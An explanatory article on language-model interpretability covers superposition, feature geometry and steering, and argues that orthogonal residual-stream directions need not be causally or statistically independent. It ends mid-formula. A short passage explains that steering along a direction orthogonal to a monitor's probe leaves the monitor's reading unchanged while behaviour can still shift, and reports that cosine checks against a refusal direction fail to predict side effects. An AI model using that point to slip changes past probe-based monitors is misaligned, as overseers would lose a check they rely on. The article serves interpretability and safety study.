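# Why orthogonal directions in a language model's residual stream need not be independent features

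## What do "direction", "feature" and "independent" mean inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. While it runs, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many researchers describe a concept, such as the past tense, as a direction in the space of possible lists. Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. Researchers often conclude that concepts with orthogonal directions are independent, meaning that someone can change one inside the model without changing the other. This is correct for a single step of arithmetic, but it can fail over the many steps that a language model performs.

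### The residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes a new vector and adds it on:

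x after the layer = x + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

At any depth, the stream is just the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its output. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself,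 and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as tense or sentiment. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated a large set of sentences labeled for both. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is present tense and positive, while a sentence about a malevolent dragon that damaged the land is past tense and negative.

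The linear representation hypothesis connects features like these to vectors. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has its own direction, and the model's vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Let z₁ be tense, with +1 for past and −1 for present, and let z₂ be sentiment, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The tense and sentiment terms add up to a₁ − a₂ for the dragon sentence and −a₁ + a₂ for the scientist sentence. Other terms represent everything else about each sentence. Computing the values z from the words may take complicated non-linear steps, and only the last step, from values to vector, is a plain sum. The sum can have more terms than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

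Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this, which is that matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's computation, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, but the evidence is more mixed than this popularity suggests. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, language models appear to lay out the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, from features such as sentiment and the latitude of cities, but it is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample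 is not one of the features the hypothesis covers.

The survey also makes a distinction that matters for independence, between information the stream contains and information the model uses. A researcher may be able to decode a feature from the stream even if the model doesn't use it to produce its output. Decoding shows only that the vector contains the information. If changing the feature changes the text, the rest of the network is responding to it.

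### Dot products and angles

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If r is a vector of length 1, then r·x is how far x extends along r, and researchers use that number to measure how strongly the feature associated with r is present. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

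In a two-dimensional example, the tense direction is t = (1, 0), the sentiment direction is s = (0, 1), and the current vector is x = (3, 2). The tense reading is x·t = 3, the sentiment reading is x·s = 2, and the two directions are orthogonal because t·s = 0. If a researcher deletes the tense component, x becomes (0, 2) and the sentiment reading is still 2.

If the sentiment direction is instead s = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, its cosine with t is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The sentiment reading for the same x = (3, 2) is now 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Deleting the tense component lowers it to 1.6. An edit meant to change only tense has removed more than half of the sentiment reading, which is the problem orthogonality is supposed to rule out.

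### How researchers find directions

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means. One runs the model on texts that show the concept and texts that show its opposite, averages the vectors from each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors this way for 1,036 concepts, using 1,000 stories for each pole of each concept. To estimate how much of each vector is noise, the study makes two versions of it from separate halves of the stories. Related concepts often have similar directions, but for every concept the gap to its nearest neighbour is more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

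A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "past tense", from a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. Its weights form a direction. Researchers have to choose a concept in advance to use a probe or a difference of means, but not to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions. Researchers afterwards inspect which inputs activate each direction.

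These methods can give different directions for the same feature, and not only because of noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which is what the sum contains when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. In the tilted layout, the representation vectors are (1, 0) for tense and (0.6, 0.8) for sentiment. The probe vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the tense vector and 0 with the sentiment vector. The probe vector (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Both features can therefore be read exactly, even though their representation vectors are 53 degrees apart and so not orthogonal.

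Reading one feature without interference from another requires its probe vector to be orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector. Garg and colleagues prove that the representation vectors of different features can be almost parallel while linear probes still recover every value to good accuracy. Their construction adds one large shared vector to all the representations and a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the probes. If every vector must have length 1 and the readings must be nearly exact, a feature's two vectors coincide and different features get orthogonal directions. At least one recent result suggests that real models do not always obey anything like that restriction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) finds that, in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the vector used to read a mathematical concept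 is nearly orthogonal to the vector that makes the model write that concept's name. Someone who reports the angle between two features therefore has to say which vectors they measured.

### How researchers change them

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the stream while the model runs, so x becomes x + αv. A positive α should strengthen the feature and a negative α weaken it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steers at one layer near the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt and reply, with a scaling factor that keeps strengths comparable between layers.

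Ablation deletes the part of x that lies along v. If v has length 1, x becomes x − (v·x)v, and the reading along v becomes zero. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) studies how models decline harmful requests. It ablates at all layers but adds or subtracts at only one, which it describes as common practice.

### Three claims under one word

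Suppose a researcher has a tense direction t and a sentiment direction s and reports that the two are "independent". The word could mean that the directions are orthogonal (t·s = 0), a geometric property that anyone with the two vectors can check without running the model.

It could also mean that tense and sentiment are statistically independent, so that knowing the tense of a sentence doesn't help predict its sentiment. Whether this is true depends on the collection of text. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences in which, by default, the labels for tense, sentiment, voice and subject area are close to uncorrelated. They can raise the correlation between a chosen pair of labels by sampling some combinations more often. Ordinary text can't be controlled in this way, and a set of customer reviews might have more complaints in the past tense because people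 complain about things that have already happened. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, criticise earlier theoretical work for concentrating on uncorrelated features when real ones, such as "December" and "Christmas", occur together.

The remaining possibility is causal independence, where a researcher can, for example, steer the model from present to past tense without changing the sentiment of what it writes. The direct way to test this is to intervene on the model. Mueller and colleagues steer one feature at a time and use probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept changes, including the ones they did not steer.

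Orthogonal directions can have statistically dependent readings. Suppose a model has orthogonal directions for tense and sentiment, and it reads a corpus in which every past-tense sentence is negative and every present-tense sentence is positive. The two readings will be perfectly correlated, although the directions are still orthogonal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) formally proves that orthogonality does not imply independence in spaces of three or more dimensions. Its counterexample is a point drawn at random from the surface of a sphere. The coordinate axes are orthogonal, but if one coordinate is close to 1, the others must be close to 0, so each carries information about the rest. The proof also shows that independent readings do not imply orthogonal vectors.

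Published work often switches from one sense to another without saying so. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, writes that two feature directions can "be changed independently" only when their dot product is zero. Braun calls this criterion idealised and adds that orthogonality is rarely perfect in practice, but the claim still draws a causal conclusion from geometry. The "only" is also too strong for representation vectors. In the tilted layout above, steering along the tense vector (1, 0) does not change the reading of the sentiment probe (0, 1.25), even though the tense and sentiment vectors have a cosine of 0.6.

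*Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) concludes that most pairs of representations are "semantically independent by default" because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. The premise is right, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016 in size. But this seems to count against the conclusion. If nearly any two arbitrary vectors are close to orthogonal, then near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart.

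### The argument from one line of algebra

There is nonetheless a good argument behind the habit. Let r and v be directions of length 1 with r·v = 0, and remove v from the stream:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

The reading along r does not change. This holds for every x, whatever the text is about, whichever other features are active and however they correlate. Steering also leaves the reading unchanged at any strength, because r·(x + αv) = r·x + α(r·v) = r·x. If the directions are not orthogonal, steering shifts the reading by α(r·v), so the reading stays the same only when the dot product is zero. Transformer blocks read the stream through matrices, so any part of the next block that reads the stream only along r receives the same number as before. Wollschläger and colleagues give the ablation version of this identity as the intuition behind the common view, and remark that orthogonality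 is "often considered an indicator of causal independence".

The identity holds only at the point of intervention, because x is the vector at one layer and one token position at the moment of the change. The next block takes the whole vector as input, including the changed part along v, and its output can add a component along r to the stream.

It also assumes that the model reads the feature along r. Suppose tense and sentiment have the orthogonal representation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a later block reads sentiment along (0.3, 1). Adding 2 units of tense leaves the researcher's sentiment reading unchanged but raises the model's by 0.6.

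### What depends on the inference

People who steer models want to know beforehand what else will change. Ong and colleagues describe a widespread check, which is to compute the cosine between a new steering direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests, and to treat a low value as a sign that steering will have little effect on refusal. Across the three models they tested, that cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. A stricter precaution is to subtract the overlap, which makes the steering vector exactly orthogonal to the protected direction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tried this at every layer, and steering could still bring out the untargeted behaviour, at rates of up to 80 percent.

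Suppose a monitor tracks r·x for signs of an unwanted behaviour, and someone steers the model at the same layer by adding a multiple of v, a direction orthogonal to r. The steering can't change the monitor's reading at that layer, because r·v = 0, but it may still change the model's behaviour through later layers. An unchanged reading there is therefore no evidence that the steering was harmless.

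## How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions. A language model with 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream almost certainly represents more than 4,096 features, since people write about far more people, places and topics than that. If each feature has its own direction, some of those directions can't be orthogonal to each other. Storing features this way is called superposition, and it causes interference, which is the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another.

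### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy network whose features they chose themselves. Its input is a list x of n feature values (the values that the previous section called z). A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h with only d dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

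ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and b is a list of learned constants called biases, one for each feature. The vector h stands in for the residual stream, and column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i.

The training data are random numbers. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal chance, independently of the other features. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

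L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network's only task is to give back the list that went in, and errors on important features cost more.

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of feature vectors, with Wᵢ·Wⱼ in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is a squared length, near 1 for a feature that the network stores and near 0 for one that it drops. Each off-diagonal entry is the interference between two features, meaning the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the raw reading of feature i. Perfect copying would require WᵀW to be the identity matrix, which has rank n. That is impossible when n is larger than d, because the rank of WᵀW is at most d.

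Without the ReLU, the network stores the d most important features in orthogonal directions, one for each feature, and drops the rest, however sparse the data are. Elhage and colleagues explain this with two opposing terms in the loss. Storing another feature lowers the loss, while overlaps between feature directions add a penalty that grows with the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². In the linear network, the benefit of storing more than d features never exceeds this penalty.

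A ReLU lets a network store two features in one dimension with little error if they are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both readings are 0. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the average squared error, summed over both features, is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 for sharing the dimension and 0.05 for storing only one feature. Without the ReLU, a linear reading of h can explain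 at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

### From dedicated dimensions to polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored only the five most important, like the linear network. As they made the features sparser, it began to store more, and the less important features started sharing dimensions before the more important ones did. At first, the features that shared dimensions formed antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other. At higher sparsity, they formed other shapes.

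To study the shapes, they gave 400 features equal importance in a network with 30 dimensions. They then calculated the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A stored feature that is orthogonal to all the others has D = 1. Each feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/2, because its partner's direction counts as much in the sum as its own. The trained values cluster at fractions like these, including 3/4 for four features arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions, 2/3 for a triangle in a plane, and 2/5 for a pentagon. The shapes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of these arrangements, proving that when the features use up all the available dimensions, each lies in a single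 eigenspace of WWᵀ (a subspace in which this matrix scales every vector by the same factor), and features in different eigenspaces don't interfere.

All 400 features have the same importance and sparsity and are statistically independent, so nothing in the data distinguishes one pair of features from another. Even so, in a layer of antipodal pairs, each feature has a cosine of −1 with one other feature and 0 with all the rest. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared two toy networks trained from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights matched between the two networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. Longer training made the interference more regular, but it still differed between the two networks. In this setting, the angle between two features is mostly an accident of training and carries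 no information about how the features are related.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. We can label the features A to E, with directions at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The cosine between neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.309, and the cosine between all other pairs is cos 144° = −0.809. No two directions are orthogonal, even though the features are independent.

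If A alone is active with a value of 1, the raw reading is 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. A bias of −0.309 also brings B and E down to zero, which removes the remaining false signals, but it lowers A to 0.691. The network can correct this by making all five vectors about 1.2 times as long and enlarging the bias to match. The table uses vectors of length 1.

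| Active features | Raw readings of A, B, C, D, E | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When the neighbours A and B are active together, each raises the other's reading and the output is right. When A and C are active together, the output contains B, which was not in the input, and omits both A and C. No other way of reading h would fix this, because the directions of A and C add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of B, which makes h the same as for a weak B alone. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. But if each feature is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active on only 2.3 percent of inputs, so training produces a network that stores all five features despite those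 errors.

Steering can also defeat the clean-up. The bias is just large enough to cancel the interference from training values, which never go above 1. If someone adds 2 units of A to an empty vector, B and E each get a raw reading of 0.618 and an output of 0.309. Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness by adding up many small overlaps that push one output the same way. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

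### Why near-orthogonality is cheap

Five directions in a plane can't avoid large overlaps, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are usually close to orthogonal. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that the first of two random unit vectors is (1, 0, 0, …), their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, the source of the earlier figure of 0.016. About 99.9 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, which puts them within three degrees of a right angle.

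A very large set of random directions can also have every pair nearly orthogonal. In the construction that Garg and colleagues use, the probability that a given pair in d dimensions has a cosine above μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). For d = 4,096, this gives 10,000 random directions at least an 87 percent chance of having no pair above 0.1. With a limit of 0.2, 10¹⁷ directions have an even better chance.

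A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart. A cosine of 0.3 would be far more informative, because it is 19 standard deviations from zero and chance can't plausibly explain it. The standard deviation of 1/√d is only a rough baseline, though. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that the vectors in a language model don't spread evenly over the whole space, which makes chance overlaps larger. A better baseline would be the cosines between many unrelated concepts in the same model.

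### How small can all the overlaps be at once?

The Welch bound, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, apply to language models, limits what any arrangement can achieve. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair has a cosine whose size is no smaller than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than d, this is close to 1/√d. Shi and colleagues derive a related bound on the total, showing that the squared cosines of all pairs, with each pair counted in both orders, sum to at least n(n − d)/d. In the proof, the squared entries of WᵀW have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to n and at most d of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least n²/d, with the minimum reached when those d are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − d)/d.

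For five vectors in a plane, the minimum total overlap is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it. Antipodal pairs also reach the minimum for 2d features in d dimensions, although nearly all of their cosines are zero. The two arrangements distribute the overlap differently, but neither eliminates it. When a network makes some pairs exactly orthogonal, all of the overlap is among the remaining pairs.

With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible typical overlap (the root mean square of the cosines) is 0.0153. For random directions, it is 0.0156, so careful arrangement could hardly improve the average, though it could still reduce the worst overlaps. Ideally, every pair would have a cosine of the same size, but Liu and colleagues point out that this is impossible for more than d(d + 1)/2 vectors, which is about 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

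### How many features fit?

How many features a network can store depends on how many are active at once, k, and on how later layers read them. Garg and colleagues require fixed linear probes to recover every feature to within an error ε, for every possible combination of k active features. If the cosine between any two feature directions is below ε/k in magnitude, k active features can't shift any reading by more than ε, even if all their errors have the same sign. Random directions for n features meet this condition when the number of dimensions, d, is on the order of k² log n / ε². Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of representation and probe vectors can do much better, because all of them need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active together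 requires roughly four times as many dimensions.

On a typical input the errors have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the k overlaps, each about 1/√d in size, add up to about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Vompa uses this to prove that, for random directions and a typical input, on the order of k log n dimensions are enough. For a million features with ten active at a time, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of failure, the strict guarantee holds with about 24,000 dimensions and Vompa's with about 1,350. With a hundred features active, the figures are 2.4 million and 13,500. The gap matters when people use a linear probe as a monitor, because a probe that works on ordinary text may still fail on an unusual combination of features.

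Non-linear readers can work with even fewer dimensions. A classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, shows that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover every combination exactly. The reader has to search for the smallest list of feature values consistent with h, which a single layer can't do. According to Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear probe hardly helps. Vompa suggests that transformers could do this search over several layers, which would let them store features too densely for an ordinary sparse autoencoder to recover, since it reads them in one step.

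A layer may store an exponential number of features, but a network can't compute an arbitrary set of that many new features from them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute new features, such as "A and B are both active", from features in superposition. If one architecture of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any chosen set of such features, the size of that set can grow only about as fast as d²/log d.

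### Superposition in real models

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that language models use superposition, but nobody knows how many features they hold. The clearest case is the matrix at the end of the model that scores the possible next tokens. It has a direction for each of 50,000 or more tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions can't all be orthogonal. Liu and colleagues examined this matrix in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between token directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This fits their theory of superposition, but random directions have the same average, so the result isn't evidence of any special arrangement. Shi and colleagues add that the study treats tokens as features and doesn't measure the middle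 layers.

Evidence from inside the network is less direct. Researchers first proposed superposition to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can exist without it. If two features each lie along a different neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of those neurons, each feature will activate both neurons, although the features' directions are still orthogonal. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Gurnee and others in which no single early-layer neuron picked out a certain compound word, but the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from similar phrases. Gurnee and others interpreted this as superposition, but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

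Sparse autoencoders look for individual features, but the number of directions in an autoencoder is not a count of the model's features, because researchers choose that number before training. One autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million directions, of which about 12 million were ever active. In a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, many directions probably overlap, according to its developers. Olah and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they were training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worried that they would eventually need billions.

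There may also be no definite set of features to count. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different directions, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into narrower ones in a larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set could still exist. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a small autoencoder recovers the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger size. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across different training collections, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis. These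 results support a common core of features, but many of each autoencoder's features still had no match. Peng and colleagues do not know the total number of features but say it is likely very large.

### Where the toy model may mislead

Elhage and colleagues thought the regular shapes "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly peculiar to their set-up. Even within the toy model, the shapes don't always appear. Olah and colleagues found clean pentagons when each feature was active on a quarter of inputs. When each was active on one input in a thousand, the geometry was no longer clean, though the interference still stayed below a definite limit. The loss function also affects how many features a network handles. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features.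 Trained with squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When the loss punished large errors more heavily, it shared its neurons among all 100.

The toy features are also known in advance, and each is a single number with its own direction. In a real model, researchers have to estimate the directions, and some concepts may need more than one. Features can also overlap for reasons other than tight packing. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference from structural interference. A model might reuse the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two almost never appear together, which would be incidental. It might place the days of the week in a shared plane because their order matters, which would be structural. An edit that removed incidental overlap would remove only noise, but removing structural overlap could destroy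 something the model uses.

Sparsity varies much more in language than in most of the toy experiments, because some words and topics are common and most are rare. When Liu and colleagues gave the features of their own toy model unequal frequencies, the common features had nearly orthogonal directions, while the directions of rare features overlapped more. How far a feature's direction is from the others may therefore depend on how often the feature occurs, regardless of what it means.

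The assumption that features occur independently is the least likely to hold. Olah and colleagues expect features in practice to be correlated. Peng and colleagues note that if two features always appear together, no method could use the data to tell them apart. Weaker correlations leave features separable but change which ones a network places at right angles.

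## How do correlations between features decide which directions are orthogonal?

The toy features in the previous section switched on independently of one another, but real features often don't. When Elhage and colleagues trained their toy network on features that always appear together, those features ended up at right angles whenever the network had enough dimensions. In such a network, a right angle can indicate that two features are strongly dependent.

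### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Elhage and colleagues created two kinds of dependence. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, and each active feature then takes its own value between 0 and 1. They compare this to an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes appear together because they all belong to animals. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. The network is the one from the previous section, and these were the typical results:

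| Features | Dimensions | Layout after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Partners point in opposite directions |
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Partners are at right angles |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | Partners are side by side in a hexagon, or merge |
| Two correlated sets of three | 3 | Each set is at right angles, with members of the other set opposite |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Each set is at right angles, or nearly so |

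Correlated features become orthogonal if there is room. With less room they lie close together, and with even less they merge into a single direction. Anticorrelated features share a dimension, ideally by pointing in opposite directions. The hexagon also depends on the correlations, since six independent features in a plane do not form one.

### What it costs to share a dimension

Correlated features get separate dimensions because features that share one interfere when they are active together. Suppose two features, a and b, point in opposite directions along a single dimension. The network stores a − b and, as in the earlier example of a shared dimension, reads both features correctly unless they are active together. If both are active and a is larger, the outputs are a − b and 0, so each is too low by b. Each output is always too low by the smaller of the two values, so the total squared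 error is 2·min(a, b)². When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, min(a, b)² averages 1/6, so each joint appearance adds an average of 1/3 to the squared error.

The expected error is therefore one third of the probability that both features are active. If each feature is active with probability p, this comes to

- 0 if they never appear together,
- p²/3 if they are independent,
- p/3 if they always appear together.

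At p = 0.01, the last figure is 100 times the one for independent features.

A network with only one dimension for the pair has other options. It can merge the features, storing (a + b)/√2 and reading both as (a + b)/2. Or it can store one feature and always guess the average for the other. These are the expected errors for all three options at p = 0.01:

| Use of the single dimension | Never together | Independent | Always together |
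|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00333 |
| Merged | 0.00333 | 0.00331 | 0.00083 |
| One feature stored, the other guessed | 0.00331 | 0.00331 | 0.00331 |

When two features always appear together, merging them works best. Giving them opposite directions is slightly worse than leaving one of them out.

With a second dimension, the network could make the two features orthogonal and reduce the error to zero in every case. The error would fall by 0.00083 for a correlated pair, by 0.00003 for an independent pair, and not at all for a pair that never appears together. The reduction is about 25 times as large for the correlated pair as for the independent one. Because training reduces the total error, it tends to make correlated features orthogonal and let features that rarely appear together overlap.

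The same reasoning explains the hexagon. Each of the three pairs occupies two neighbouring corners, with the first pair at 0 and 60 degrees. If both features in that pair have the value 1, each gets a raw reading of 1.5, because the cosine between them is 0.5. The other four readings are zero or negative, so a ReLU outputs zero for all four and no false signal remains. If the partners were 120 degrees apart instead, their sum would point at the feature between them. That feature would get a reading of 1 although it was absent, and the two present features would get only 0.5 each.

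### Orthogonal within a topic, overlapping between topics

The experiment with two sets of ten features shows that the angle between two directions can be misleading about whether their features are independent. Within each set, the ten directions form what Elhage and colleagues call a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If they were exactly orthogonal, each set would span the ten-dimensional space, so the squared cosines between any direction in one set and the ten directions in the other would add up to 1. A cosine between the sets would then have a typical size of √0.1, or about 0.32.

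Two features from the same set have orthogonal directions even though they always switch on together. At p = 0.01, the correlation coefficient between their values is about 0.75. Features from different sets are statistically independent, but their directions overlap. Using orthogonality to judge whether two features are independent would therefore give the wrong answer for nearly every pair in this network.

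Elhage and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen in real networks. If it did, the features active in chemistry texts, for example, might have almost no superposition among themselves, and researchers could study them with methods that assume none. Editing one of those features would barely change the readings of the others. It would still disturb the readings of features from other topics that share the same space, but those features would normally matter little in a chemistry text.

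Inferring orthogonality from independence also requires care. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their theory with an imagined network that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite directions on a separate axis. They reason that a coin toss gives no help in the hand game, "and thus the concepts are encoded in orthogonal subspaces". But this layout would reproduce every combination of hand and coin result exactly even if rock always came with heads. The right angle between the two groups is useful because a hand and a coin result can be present at the same time, whereas features that exclude each other can have overlapping directions without interfering.

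The angle between two features can change when a third feature becomes rarer. Elhage and colleagues started with five independent features arranged as a pentagon and made one of them rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution no longer represented it and arranged the other four as a square. Neighbouring features that had been 72 degrees apart were now at right angles, although their own statistics had not changed.

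### When two features become one

Merging is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions along which a dataset varies most. For two correlated features of equal size, the first principal component is their sum, (a + b)/√2, and the second is their difference, (a − b)/√2. A network with space for only one of these keeps the sum, because dropping it would cause more error.

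Elhage and colleagues followed this process in the network with three correlated pairs and two dimensions by varying how often the features were active. When the features were active on up to about 5 percent of inputs, each of the six had its own direction. Between 5 and 15 percent, one pair merged, and between 15 and 20 percent, two did. From about 25 percent, all three pairs had merged, and above 50 percent the solution was much like PCA. The more often different pairs are active at once, the less well a ReLU can separate them, so the network loses its advantage over a purely linear one.

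Merged features share a single direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. The network no longer represents any difference between them, so no edit to its internal state can change one without changing the other.

### Overlap that carries information

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap, treated so far as an error for the network to avoid or clean up, can also help when features are correlated. They call this constructive interference. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network stores both along the same direction with vectors of length 1/√2. Each word then adds 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to its partner's, so when both words are present, both readings are exactly 1.

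Bag-of-Words Superposition tests the idea on real text. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each training example is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The ReLU network from the toy experiments is trained to compress this list into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The features are known exactly, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real writing.

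In a network of this kind, the output for "Christmas" depends partly on the other words in the input. When "Christmas" is the only word, its output is about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the held-out examples that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the output closer to 1, with "December" among the main contributors. A negative bias and the ReLU usually prevent a false positive when related words appear without "Christmas". "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network can hardly reconstruct it from an input with no other words, but it captures more than half of the word's variation in ordinary text, because the band members' surnames and other related words contribute to the output.

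For a purely linear network, the effect has an exact form. Suppose the training data, after subtracting the averages, lie entirely within a d-dimensional subspace. The best solution makes WᵀW the projection onto that subspace, which leaves every example unchanged. The interference on feature i is then

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ

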